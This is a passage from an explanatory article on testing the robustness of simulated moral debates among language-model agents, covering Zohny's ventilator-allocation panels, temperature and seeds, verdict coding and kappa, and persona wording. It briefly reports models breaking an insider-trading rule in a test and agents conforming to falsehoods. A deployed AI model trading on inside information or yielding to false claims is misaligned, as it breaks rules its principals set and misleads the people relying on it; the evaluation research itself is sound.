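# Multiverse and sensitivity analysis of simulated moral debates

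## What a simulated moral debate is, and why one run settles little

A simulated moral debate is an exchange in which language-model agents, usually assigned different moral views, discuss a dilemma and produce a verdict. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue the text it receives. An agent is a language model instructed to play a particular role. Researchers build these debates to map moral disagreement, to teach ethics, or to try out a policy before a real committee sees it. They must decide how to word the roles, who speaks first, how to count the votes, and much else, and the verdict may depend on those choices. In multiverse and sensitivity analysis, researchers rerun the debate under many defensible combinations of choices to see how often the verdict holds and which choices change it.

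### Two panels and one verdict

Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, presents a system called ADEPT (AI Deliberative Ethics Protocol Toolkit) and tries it on a shortage of ventilators. A fictional English health authority expects 58 eligible patients within 72 hours and has 32 machines. A panel of six personas must recommend one of four allocation rules:

1. Rank patients by short-term chance of survival, reassess every 48 hours, and allow the triage committee to move a ventilator from a patient who is getting worse to somebody else.
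2. Rank patients in the same way, and hold a lottery only where patients tie for the last machine. People from the most deprived areas and front-line health staff get an extra ticket.
3. Rank patients once, and never withdraw a ventilator in order to reallocate it.
4. Follow rule 1, with a bonus point for essential workers.

Zohny ran two debates that differed only in two of the six seats. The votes fell as follows.

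| Persona | Debate 1 | Debate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Rule 2 | Rule 2 |
| Intensive-care nurse | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
| Consequentialist | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
| Virtue ethicist | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
| Catholic bioethicist | Rule 2 | not present |
| Care ethicist | Rule 2 | not present |
| Deontologist | not present | Rule 3 |
| Legal arbiter | not present | Rule 2 |

Rule 2 won by four votes to two in both debates. Zohny's abstract describes it as a weighted lottery, but the lottery only breaks ties. "Prognosis-first lottery", the phrase in *Press Replay on Ethics*, Zohny's blog account of the study for the Uehiro Oxford Institute, is closer. The coalitions supporting the rule were quite different. In the first debate, the care ethicist worried about trust between families and clinicians, and the Catholic bioethicist held that taking a ventilator from one patient to give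 to another comes close to intentional killing. In the second, the legal arbiter argued that no English authority supports such a withdrawal, and the consequentialist switched sides after also weighing lawsuits, lost public trust and staff attrition. The vote tables show that three of the four personas on both panels changed their vote, although the abstract reports that all four did.

Two runs show that this system can produce this verdict with two different panels, and that a persona's vote is not a fixed property of the persona. They show much less about why. Both the paper and the blog post link the nurse's change of mind to the legal arbiter's arguments. That is plausible, but Zohny never ran the first panel a second time, so the nurse might have switched anyway. Nobody knows how often personas would vote differently in a plain repeat. If, for illustration, each of the four continuing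 personas had an even chance of doing so, independently of the others, three or more would switch in 5 repeats out of 16 on average, without any new arguments.

The matching verdicts are weak evidence too. If each panel had a 50 percent chance of choosing rule 2, both would choose it one time in four; even at 22 percent, both would choose it about one time in twenty. A bias in the model could also explain the agreement. One model wrote all twelve ballots, and Zohny suggests that it may lean towards solutions that look equitable or uncontroversial, whatever the personas say. Such a bias would make the two panels agree, and the result would look the same as if two lines of moral reasoning had converged. Zohny says that two debates are too few to assess how consistent the outcomes are.

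### The parts of a debate

Every simulated debate starts from a written dilemma, often with a fixed list of answers. The list makes votes easy to count, but the verdict then depends on how the answers are worded. In ADEPT, rules 1, 3 and 4 each specify whether the committee may take a ventilator away for another patient's sake. Rule 2 does not cover this, but the personas read it as forbidding withdrawal, and several voted for it for that reason. One more sentence in the rule might have changed those votes. Other researchers use dilemmas from real life. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. It allows five verdicts, including that everybody was at fault and that the post gives too little information.

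Each agent also has a persona, a set of instructions that tells it which moral view or role to represent. ADEPT keeps each persona in a separate file, with fields for its guiding principle, typical questions, decision criteria, style of argument and forbidden moves. These instructions can determine much of the outcome before the debate begins. For example, a deontologist instructed never to use one patient as a means to save another would be unlikely to vote for rule 1, however well the nurse argued.

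The base model is the trained language model that generates the agents' text. All eight of Zohny's personas ran on OpenAI's o3, so the members of each panel had different instructions but the same base model. The Reddit study instead paired different base models against each other, using GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The rounds determine what each participant reads and when. ADEPT has opening statements, rebuttals and a secret ballot, and each new prompt contains the scenario, the four rules and the dialogue so far. In the head-to-head debates of *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, both models give a verdict before any debate and have up to four rounds in all to agree. If their first verdicts match, argument plays no part in the outcome. Claude and GPT agreed at once on 66.1 percent of the dilemmas, later on 24.5 percent, and never on the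 remaining 9.4 percent. The other two pairings agreed at once on a little over half.

At the end of a debate, each agent states a final position, which ADEPT's software reads from a tagged vote. An aggregation rule then turns the positions into one verdict. In Zohny's debates, a simple count was enough to produce a verdict, but the margin in the first was narrow. If one member of the majority had joined the two supporters of rule 1, the panel would have split three to three. A rule requiring unanimity would have returned "no agreement" in both debates.

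Each of these choices is a setting. A complete combination of settings is a specification, and one execution of the debate under it is a run. Zohny's study has two specifications with one run each.

### Seed, temperature and chance

Even a complete specification does not fix what the agents will write. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every step it computes a score *z* for each candidate token, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The temperature *T* governs the conversion:

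*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

If two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the higher-scoring one 73 percent of the time at temperature 1, 81 percent at 0.7 (the temperature Zohny reports), and more than 99 percent at 0.2. At temperature 0, by convention, it always picks the higher-scoring one.

The draws come from a random-number generator, and the seed is the number that starts it. The same seed gives the same sequence of draws, so in principle a researcher who fixes the seed can reproduce a debate word for word. In practice this often fails. Some commercial services accept no seed, or promise only that results will be mostly the same. Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee identical results either, because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the sum of a long list depends very slightly on the order of addition. A server that processes many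 users' requests together may change that order from one moment to the next. This usually does not matter, but when two tokens are almost tied, rounding can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice. In a debate the difference spreads further, because each agent's speech goes into the prompts of all the others.

Some measurements of run-to-run variation exist, though not for debates. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses a test in which a model acts as a stock trader and can profit from inside information. With the temperature held constant, the violation rate still differed by 3 to 10 percentage points across six repeats of 300 trials each. If that figure is the gap between the highest and lowest repeats, its size is unremarkable, because independent draws at a violation rate of 30 percent would produce a gap of about 7 points. Lowering the temperature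 did not reduce the variation, which is surprising because outputs should vary little at low temperatures.

Temperature did change the average in that test. One model, DeepSeek V3.1, broke the rule in 5.3 percent of trials at temperature 0 and in 53.3 percent at 0.6. Setting the temperature to 0 to remove noise may therefore leave the noise in place and change the model's moral behavior. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found a smaller effect in debates on factual questions. A higher temperature raised the share of answers that agents changed on self-reflection from 39 to 47 percent, while the share they changed to conform with their peers stayed between 26 and 29 percent.

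### Three methods from other fields

Social scientists ran into a related problem with ordinary statistics. Two competent people can analyse the same data in different, equally defensible ways and reach opposite conclusions, but a published paper usually contains only one analysis. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traces the remedy, called multiverse analysis, to a 2016 paper by Steegen and colleagues. The researcher lists the decisions that could have gone otherwise, finds legitimate alternatives for each, discards the combinations that make no sense, and runs the analysis for every combination that remains. The reader then sees the whole spread of results and which choices change the conclusion.

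For example, a 2014 paper claimed that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because they seem less threatening, so people take fewer precautions. Critics replied with other analyses in which the effect vanished. In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) identified five decisions behind the original result, including which extreme storms to leave out and how to measure the femininity of a name. These decisions could reasonably be combined in 1,728 ways. The effect was in the claimed direction in 1,704 of these analyses, but statistically significant in only 37.

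The results depend heavily on which specifications count as "reasonable". In the 2020 published version of *Specification curve analysis*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson require a specification to fit the theory, be statistically valid and not duplicate another. They included one disputed regression model partly because a well-cited study of disaster deaths had used it, and left out another that would have needed extra variables to handle the few storms with no deaths. Another team might make different choices. The method doesn't resolve disagreements over which analyses are valid, but it separates them from disagreements over which valid analysis someone happened to report.

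Specification curve analysis adds a chart and a joint test to the basic multiverse. The chart sorts all the results by size and marks underneath which choices produced each. For the hurricanes, it shows that only a fairly odd combination of choices gives an estimate in the opposite direction. To test the results together, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the storms 500 times, which breaks any real link between name and deaths, and reran all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled set. The real names gave 37 significant specifications, and 425 of the 500 shuffled sets gave at least that many, so the original finding was no stronger than what meaningless names usually produce.

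Global sensitivity analysis comes from simulation modelling, where engineers and scientists use it to learn which uncertain inputs drive a model's output. They vary all the inputs together across their plausible ranges, then divide the variation in the output among the inputs, including the part that arises only when inputs combine. The more familiar practice of changing one input at a time can miss that part completely. For example, a debate's verdict might flip only when the personas have their alternative wording and the speaking order is also reversed. A researcher who tested each change separately would see no flip and conclude that neither affects the verdict. A multiverse that covers all four combinations would include the flip, and a global sensitivity analysis would attribute it to the interaction of wording and order.

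Linde and colleagues say that multiverse analysis remains rare in the social sciences, partly because it requires many times more computing. Automation may be changing this. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), AI agents reproduce the main estimate of each of 324 finance papers, build a grid of alternative specifications and count how many give an estimate in the same direction as the paper's claim. One agent fixes the grid before any agent estimates an alternative, so that nobody can choose specifications based on the results they produce.

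### When the settings generate the data

These methods do not carry over to simulated debates unchanged. The hurricane data are the same under all 1,728 specifications, and running one of them again returns the same number. A simulated debate has no data until somebody runs it, and a second run under the same specification produces a different transcript and different votes. Each specification therefore has a probability of returning a given verdict, and a single run tells us about as much about that probability as one toss tells us about a coin's bias.

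Ignoring the variation between runs gives badly misleading results. Suppose a researcher runs 100 specifications once each, and every one has the same 80 percent chance of returning rule 2, so the settings make no difference. About 20 runs will still end in another verdict, and readers of a specification-curve chart may try to explain each of them by its settings, such as the nurse speaking first or a higher temperature. Only repeated runs of the same specification can separate the effect of a setting from this background variation, called the noise floor.

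The shuffling test also needs rethinking. The hurricane claim was about names, so it was obvious what to shuffle. For a debate, we first have to say what the verdict is supposed to depend on.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, describe a case halfway between the two. They gave language-model agents a fixed dataset and hypothesis and left the analysis to them. They used four base models and five personas, which ranged from sceptical to openly eager to confirm the hypothesis, and ran every combination many times, keeping about 30 valid runs for each. Agents often reached opposite conclusions. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most eager persona than with the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset. Even so, a real dataset limits what an honest analyst can find, whereas the agents in a moral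 debate have only the dilemma, their instructions and one another's speeches.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a full multiverse analysis of a simulated moral debate, though new work appears quickly and an exception may exist. The studies found so far each vary a few settings. The Reddit study varies the interaction protocol and the pairing of models. *When Order Matters* (2026) varies the combination of models, the speaking order and the agents' personalities, but on multiple-choice benchmarks scored on accuracy. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* varies the order of peer answers, the prompt wording, the group size and the temperature, but also on factual questions.

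*ODD+LLM* (2026), a proposed standard for documenting social simulations with language-model agents, contains the nearest thing to a full multiverse analysis. It reruns one simulation with different items of the specification stated or left out, using 20 seeds for each version. Omitting a single item led to a qualitatively different outcome. This result comes from one simulation on one base model, and the paper makes no claim about how often omitting one item has such a large effect. For moral debates, ADEPT would be an easy place to start. Zohny has released the code, the persona files and both transcripts, so anyone can rerun the first panel and see how the nurse votes, as long as OpenAI still offers o3.

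## Stating the claim and deciding what counts as the same verdict

Before the first rerun, anyone testing whether a debate's verdict holds must write down what the debate showed and which results would count as showing it again. Transcripts are long and allow several readings, so a researcher who waits can usually find some version of the claim that the reruns support.

### Four kinds of claim

The simplest claim is that the panel picks option A. Its measure is the share of runs that end in A, so only the final verdicts matter. For instance, Zohny's two ventilator debates both ended in rule 2.

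A claim that the panel prefers A to B concerns only those two options, and the agents must be able to say they have no preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models to choose between pairs of values such as privacy and truthfulness, first in the abstract and then in concrete dilemmas. When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", they chose one of those answers in 48 to 100 percent of the abstract comparisons, depending on the model. A forced choice would have turned those answers into apparent preferences.

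Mahajan and colleagues then dropped the neutral answers and ranked the values by the rest. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the abstract ranking and the ranking from forced choices in dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because few decisive answers remained. A claim about preference should therefore come with the shares of answers that favored A, B and neither.

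A third claim is that debate moves the panel towards A. To support it, a researcher must record each agent's position before it reads the others' and compare the share choosing A before and after the debate. Zohny's personas voted only at the end, so their votes cannot show movement. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* records a first verdict. When Claude and GPT debated, Claude abandoned its first verdict in 28.2 percent of the dilemmas and GPT in 3.1 percent. A panel can also move towards A without picking it, for example if A's support grows from one of six votes to two.

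The most demanding claim is that the panel picks A for reason R, because someone must code the reasons as well as the votes. For example, "The panel picks rule 2 because withdrawing a ventilator resembles killing" might describe Zohny's first debate, but it fits the second less well, because the legal arbiter's argument there was about the lack of legal authority.

A usable written claim is specific. For the ventilator case, it might be: "In a secret ballot after two rounds, more than half of the six personas vote for rule 2. Ties and missing votes count against the claim."

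### Which outcomes count as the same

How often a verdict counts as changed depends on whether the categories are fine or coarse. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, made small changes to Reddit dilemmas and asked four models who was at fault: the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. A fifth label covered answers without a verdict. The changes flipped 12.4 percent of verdicts, but 42 percent of those flips did not change whether the narrator was blamed or cleared. If the claim is only about whether the narrator was to blame, the flip rate is about 7 percent. The choice of categories also affects comparisons between models, since 72 percent of GPT-4.1's flips left the narrator's blame unchanged, compared with 22 percent of Qwen 2.5's.

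*Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) uses two coarse categories, agree and disagree, partly because models often use the middle points of a scale inconsistently. But merging categories can produce agreement. In Zohny's second debate, the votes split between rules 2 and 3, both of which the personas read as forbidding withdrawal. That panel counts as unanimous if the only categories are "allows withdrawal" and "forbids withdrawal".

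"No agreement" should be counted as a separate outcome. Suppose 60 of 100 runs end in rule 2, 20 in another rule and 20 in deadlock. The survival rate is 60 percent of all runs, but 75 percent if the researcher drops the deadlocks. *Achieving Unanimous Consensus Through Multi-Agent Deliberation* (2025) uses the jury term "hung" for a deliberation that fails to converge. "More information needed" is different from deadlock, because a whole panel can agree on it. Undecided answers deserve attention partly because they are rare. In the kidney-allocation dilemmas of *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models could choose to flip a coin, but they expressed indecision far less often than people did.

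The analysis also needs a rule for handling refusals, and somebody should read them first. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) flags refusals and leaves them unscored. In 118 of the 121 answers flagged for one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the model discussed the dilemma but declined to rate it on a numerical scale, so these were not really refusals.

The researcher must also decide whether the verdict rests on what agents tell the group or on what they answer in private. ADEPT takes a secret ballot. According to *Believed but Not Said* (2026), most earlier studies that recorded both found that agents agree in discussion but keep or return to their own view in private. Its own agents tended to do the reverse, adopting a falsehood in private but rarely endorsing it in public. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) uses an easily copied format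 in which each agent writes a private best estimate and a public answer in every discussion round. *Phantom Consensus* (2026) also recommends keeping private first judgments. A private answer is still only text that a model writes on request. *Silent Dissent* (2026) instead examines the model's internal representations and reports that agents that yield to a majority still represent their original premise.

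Finally, the same verdict may rest on different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) gives an example in which someone offers an excuse involving a stolen car for not paying a road toll. The human annotators and the models all rejected the excuse, but most of the annotators considered it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while the models called it morally wrong. A claim that the panel picks A survives such a difference in reasons, but a claim that it picks A for reason R does not.

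A researcher making the second kind of claim needs a list of reasons. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) offers a taxonomy of moral rationales and applies it to more than 600 trolley problems. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* has a model choose up to five values from a list of 48 for each explanation, then compares two sets by dividing the number of shared values by the number of distinct values across the two. Two sets of five with three values in common score 3/7, or 0.43. Debating models that agreed on a verdict scored roughly 0.4 to 0.5. Some of this apparent difference in reasons is probably coding noise, because the coding model scored only 0.64 against itself when it coded the same explanations again with other seeds and temperatures, and 0.53 against a human.

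### How the response format can create agreement

The options offered to agents can determine the result. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), models chose between a selfish option, an altruistic one and a "balanced" one. Every model chose "balanced" every time, so the researchers removed that option. A panel of these models would have been unanimous in the pilot before any debate.

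A fixed answer format also makes models less likely to give no verdict. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models a dilemma with no instructions, 21 percent of the answers contained no verdict, compared with 0.2 to 2 percent under two prompts that asked for a label. The earlier *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) found a smaller gap for GPT-3.5, which took no side in 8.7 percent of open-ended answers and 1.9 percent of multiple-choice ones. It is less clear how forced choice changes the answers of models that do take a side, and *GYROval* (2026) describes the direction of the effect as disputed.

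The most striking example in a moral debate comes from Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*. Three agents represent the person who must decide, the person most affected and a third party. The full protocol runs as follows:

- Round 0: each agent writes a statement covering who is deciding, who is affected, what would follow, what is uncertain and what to do.
- Round 1: the agents exchange rebuttals.
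- Round 2: each agent restates its final position, and a moderator, also a language model, combines the three into a synthesis.
- Round 3: each agent accepts the synthesis, accepts it with a modification, or rejects it. The moderator then writes a second proposal that addresses the modifications.
- Round 4: each agent accepts or rejects the second proposal, with no other option.

Cooper and Velásquez compared four designs, each more structured than the one before, on five scenarios built to provoke conflict.

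| Design | What the agents could answer | Full consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Three rounds of debate | An action from a closed list | 6% |
| Open debate with a moderator | Any action, including new ones | 9% |
| Synthesis presented to the agents | Accept, accept with modification, reject | 0% |
| Vote on the amended proposal | Accept, reject | 95.1% (78 of 82) |

The top and bottom rows measure different things. In the first design, consensus required three agents to pick the same action from a list, while in the last it required them to say yes to a single proposal that the moderator had written to satisfy them. In the third row, no agent rejected the synthesis, but each wanted a different change, so the paper reports no full consensus. If "accept with modification" counts as acceptance, the figure is 100 percent.

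The consensus rate also depends on the denominator. Cooper and Velásquez planned 100 debates, but 18 produced no synthesis and never reached the vote. If those count as failures, consensus was 78 percent. In a replication on 30 everyday dilemmas, 22 of 60 debates reached agreement without needing a vote, and 35 of the other 38 ended in unanimous acceptance. That makes 57 of 60, so the "100% combined convergence" in the abstract presumably includes debates where only two of the three agents agreed.

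Cooper and Velásquez read the final vote as evidence that agents revise their positions when a moderator addresses their objections. Only 4 of the 246 individual votes were rejections, all from the affected person or the third party in scenarios where satisfying one party undermined another. Cooper and Velásquez treat these rejections as positions that no compromise could accommodate. They also warn that procedural convergence "is not stakeholder consent".

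That interpretation is plausible, since the second proposal addressed nearly all of the requested changes. But the agents also lost the option of asking for more changes at that point, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes. An accept-or-reject vote on a proposal that ignored the requests would help separate them, but the paper reports none. There are two other reasons for caution. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) points out that language models can show acquiescence, a tendency to agree with whatever statement they receive, and a vote on a single proposal does nothing to limit that tendency. Models may also prefer compromises that a model wrote. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a compromise and a reframed option to two-sided dilemmas. Fifteen models chose one of the added options 41 percent of the time when people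 had written them and 82 percent when GPT-5 had, while human participants chose them 60 and 62 percent of the time, respectively. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, so the comparison does not prove that authorship caused the difference.

Cooper and Velásquez checked whether the result depended on the choice of moderator. Full consensus was reached in 44 of 50 debates with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as moderator, compared with 36 of 40 with GPT-4o mini. In a further test on 30 dilemmas, also moderated by Sonnet, agents with the narrative prompt reached full consensus in only 52 percent of debates, compared with 63 percent for agents with a plain "think step by step" prompt. With 60 debates in each group, the difference could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that the narrative prompt produces more agreement.

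### From free text to a verdict

If agents answer in free text, a person or a model has to assign the verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used GPT-4.1-mini and gave it a definition and an example for each category, along with rules for close cases. For instance, an answer that criticises only the narrator counts as "narrator at fault", and one that criticises both sides counts as "everyone at fault". Two people then coded a sample by hand as a check.

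Two coders will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds that level:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the share of items on which the two coders agree. *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used every category as often as before. If they agree on 80 of 100 transcripts, and each labels 70 of them "rule 2" and 30 "other", then *P*ₑ is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

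Kappa can be misleading when one category is rare. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers check whether 100 altered dilemmas contained the intended change. One answered yes every time and the other 98 times. They agreed 98 percent of the time, but chance agreement (*P*ₑ) was also 0.98, so kappa was zero. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, attributes some of its near-zero and negative kappas to the same effect. The problem will also occur with a very stable debate, because nearly every transcript has the same verdict. Researchers should therefore report raw agreement and the category counts alongside kappa.

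In the Reddit study, the human coders reached a kappa of 0.57 on the five verdicts and 0.76 on whether the narrator was at fault. On a set of 59 answers, the two coders chose the same verdict as each other 67.8 percent of the time, and the same verdict as the model 47.5 and 55.9 percent of the time. The model assigned "no verdict" to 40 percent of the answers, compared with 15 to 19 percent for the coders, probably because it classified hedged advice as an abstention. Its kappa with the coders on whether the narrator was at fault was 0.79 to 0.90, so it was much more reliable on that question than on the five verdicts.

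The choice of coder can change a study's conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) repeats 37 annotation tasks from social science with many combinations of models and prompts, and finds that coding errors led to wrong statistical conclusions in 31 to 50 percent of cases. Researchers can reduce this risk by fixing the coding procedure in advance. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), three models coded the answers, but none coded its own. When they disagreed, the answer received the code less favourable to the hypothesis. The researchers had also preregistered a reliability threshold of 0.70 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two coders, and treated 0.50 as moderate reliability.

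### Coding error that looks like instability

Suppose every run of a debate ends in rule 2, but the coder has an independent 10 percent chance of mislabelling each transcript as "other". The measured survival rate will be about 90 percent. Two runs will appear to differ whenever the coder mislabels exactly one of them, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The researcher will therefore report a noise floor of 18 percent, even though the verdict never changed.

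Real variation adds to this. Suppose two runs truly differ 10 percent of the time and the coder is equally likely to err in either direction. The coder then records a true difference as a difference 82 percent of the time, and a true match as a difference 18 percent of the time. The measured rate of difference is 0.10 × 0.82 + 0.90 × 0.18 = 0.244, more than twice the true rate.

Errors that depend on the format are worse, because they look like the effect of a setting. If 15 percent of agents reach no verdict, whether they fill in a form or write freely, the forms will show 15 percent because they need no interpretation. But if a model codes the free answers and marks 40 percent as "no verdict", the format will seem to have an effect of 25 percentage points. Some of the gap between 21 percent and 0.2 to 2 percent in van Nuenen and Sachdeva may come from such errors. We can't estimate how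 much from their validation sample, because they deliberately included extra ambiguous answers.

To measure random coding error, a researcher can have the same transcripts coded twice by coders who do not know which specification produced them. Human coders are still needed to catch a bias that both codings share. In the first example above, two independent codings of the same transcript would disagree 18 percent of the time. Codings of two separate runs would disagree just as often, so no variation could be attributed to the debate.

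## Choosing which settings to vary

After writing down the claim and the coding rules, the researcher decides which settings to vary between runs. A verdict may hold under a hundred changes but fail under one that nobody tried. It may also fail only under changes that no sensible person would make.

### Candidate settings

The table gives realistic options for a debate like Zohny's. The judge is the person or model that reads the transcript and decides the verdict when the agents do not vote.

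| Setting | Realistic options | Usual status |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Many different numbers, or plain repeats if the service accepts no seed | Arbitrary |
| Temperature | 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 | Arbitrary, as long as the output stays readable |
| Persona wording | The original, rewordings by two other writers, a bulleted version | Arbitrary if the moral view stays the same |
| Seat allocation | One seat per view, two seats for one view, a different set of views | Disputed |
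| Speaking order | Original, reversed, random in every run | Arbitrary, unless the debate imitates a hearing with a fixed order |
| Number of rounds | One, two, four | Uncertain |
| Base model | Three models of similar ability from different developers, or a mixture | Depends on the claim |
| Judge | Two or three models, a trained person | Arbitrary if they are equally accurate |
| Aggregation rule | Majority, two-thirds, unanimity | Sometimes disputed |

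Three options for each of the nine settings would give 19,683 specifications before any repeats, so a researcher has good reason to leave out options that add nothing.

### Arbitrary and substantive settings

A setting is arbitrary if its options are equivalent for the question asked, and substantive if they express different moral or factual assumptions. One way to tell is to suppose that changing the setting flips the verdict, and ask how a fair-minded supporter of the claim could reply. If a new seed caused the flip, the supporter has no good reply, because the seed has nothing to do with ventilators. If a new fact in the dilemma caused it, such as a second delivery of ventilators, the supporter can reply that the question has changed. A flip counts against the claim when the setting is arbitrary, but shows where the claim applies when the setting is substantive.

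Whether a setting is arbitrary or substantive depends on the claim. Speaking order is arbitrary for the claim that a panel of six moral views prefers rule 2, but simulating a real hearing where the clinicians always present first gives a reason to keep the order fixed. The base model is arbitrary for a claim about what the moral arguments support, but substantive for a claim about how o3 behaves.

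The size of a setting's effect should not influence how the setting is sorted. Temperature, for example, is not substantive, because no moral view implies a particular temperature. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the insider-trading rule far more often at a higher temperature, and that result is therefore evidence of fragility.

Seat allocation is harder to classify. Zohny changed two of the six seats between debates. People who regard a panel as a sample of reasonable views will call this change arbitrary, since any reasonable sample should do, but people who regard each seat as a vote will say it moved power from one moral outlook to another. Even people who agree that seats are votes may disagree about whether the allocation should reflect how plausible a view is, how many people hold it, or whom the decision affects. More runs can't settle that disagreement, so the researcher should report a separate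 survival rate for each panel. Averaging over the panels would require a judgement about how much weight to give each one.

When a simulation imitates a committee that has its own aggregation rule, that rule is part of the research question. Otherwise, the choice between majority and unanimity is partly moral, because it determines how much a minority's objection counts. Technical details, such as whether the software prompts once or twice for a missing vote, are usually arbitrary.

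### Equivalent, non-equivalent and uncertain options

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, offer a finer sorting. They wrote for psychologists who analyse existing data, and they divide analytic decisions into three types:

- **Equivalent (Type E).** Evidence or theory suggests that the options are equally good ways of answering the same question. They belong in one multiverse.
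- **Non-equivalent (Type N).** Some options are objectively better justified than others, or they answer different questions. They do not belong in one multiverse, although a researcher may examine the others separately.
- **Uncertain (Type U).** Nobody knows whether the options are equivalent, or which is better. The researcher should analyse each one separately and treat the results as exploratory.

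Del Giudice and Gangestad discuss three common reasons why options may not be equivalent, and all three apply to simulated debates. First, one measure may be more accurate than another, as when one judge reads verdicts reliably and another marks hedged advice as "no verdict". Second, two analyses may estimate different effects, as when one ballot forces a choice among four rules and another includes a "no agreement" option. Third, one option, such as a temperature at which half the ballots are unreadable, may give much less precise results.

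They mainly warn that unjustified options multiply quickly. If an analysis has five decisions with two options each, and one option in each is better justified, only one of the 32 combinations is fully justified, or 3 percent. With three options per decision, the share is one in 243, or 0.4 percent. The average and the overall spread will then mostly reflect bad choices.

Del Giudice and Gangestad illustrate this with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation raises depression with a true standardised effect of 0.20. They combined 19 ways of measuring inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and 4 ways of handling outliers, which gives 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01, far below the true effect. Only 27 percent of the estimates were statistically significant, and some of those were negative. The negative estimates came mostly from specifications that controlled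 for fatigue. In the simulation, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, and controlling for a shared consequence can create a false link between its causes, in this case a negative one.

They then rebuilt the multiverse, giving a reason for every option. They kept two measures of inflammation and three outlier rules, which makes six specifications. Because a researcher might not know whether fatigue is a cause or a consequence of depression, they kept two separate sets of six, one for each assumption. The rebuilt multiverse left out about 99 percent of the original specifications.

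Broken settings can also distort the results of a simulated debate. Suppose rule 2 always wins when the agents work properly, but an analyst adds a second base model too weak to follow its persona and a second temperature so high that the speeches make no sense. Three-quarters of the specifications then contain at least one broken option. If these specifications return one of the four rules at random, rule 2's survival rate falls from 100 percent to about 44 percent. If the software instead records rule 2 whenever it cannot read a ballot, the broken specifications will add false support for rule 2.

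Researchers who are allowed to exclude options can exclude the inconvenient ones. In response to this concern, Del Giudice and Gangestad say that researchers must publish and defend both the list of options and the reason for each exclusion. That helps only if the reasons are open to challenge and the researcher gave them before seeing the results. Del Giudice and Gangestad also anticipate the complaint that six specifications are too few to be credible, but a large number does not indicate quality if most of the specifications are poor.

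Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, describe a later dispute on this point. Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran 3.6 billion specifications of political science research, counted the significant estimates, and concluded that findings in the field lack robustness. Auspurg objected that many of the specifications were badly justified, and that the estimates became more stable once most of these were removed. Ganslmeier and Vlandas replied that the method helps show which assumptions matter, which is a weaker claim than their original one and easier to defend. A researcher can learn something from a doubtful option by examining it separately, but including it in an overall count gives it the same weight as the other options.

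Linde and colleagues also repeat a warning about an "illusion of probability", the mistake of treating the most common result in a multiverse as the one most likely to be correct. The share of specifications in which a debate's verdict holds depends on which options the analyst chose to include, so holding in 80 percent of them does not give the verdict an 80 percent chance of being right.

### How persona format changed two simulations

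Options that look equivalent to a researcher can have very different effects on a language model. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured these differences in two simulations, neither of which involved a moral debate.

The first was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Two agents running on the same base model played ten rounds, and Ye and colleagues repeated each condition 30 times. Both agents had the persona of a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. The researchers wrote this persona in three formats: two sentences of prose, a bulleted list and a small table.

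GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 percent of rounds with the prose version and 23.0 percent with the bulleted list, a fall of 75.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 62.0 to 88.3). The change in cooperation rate was different for other models.

| Base model | From prose to list | From prose to table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 points | −1.2 points |
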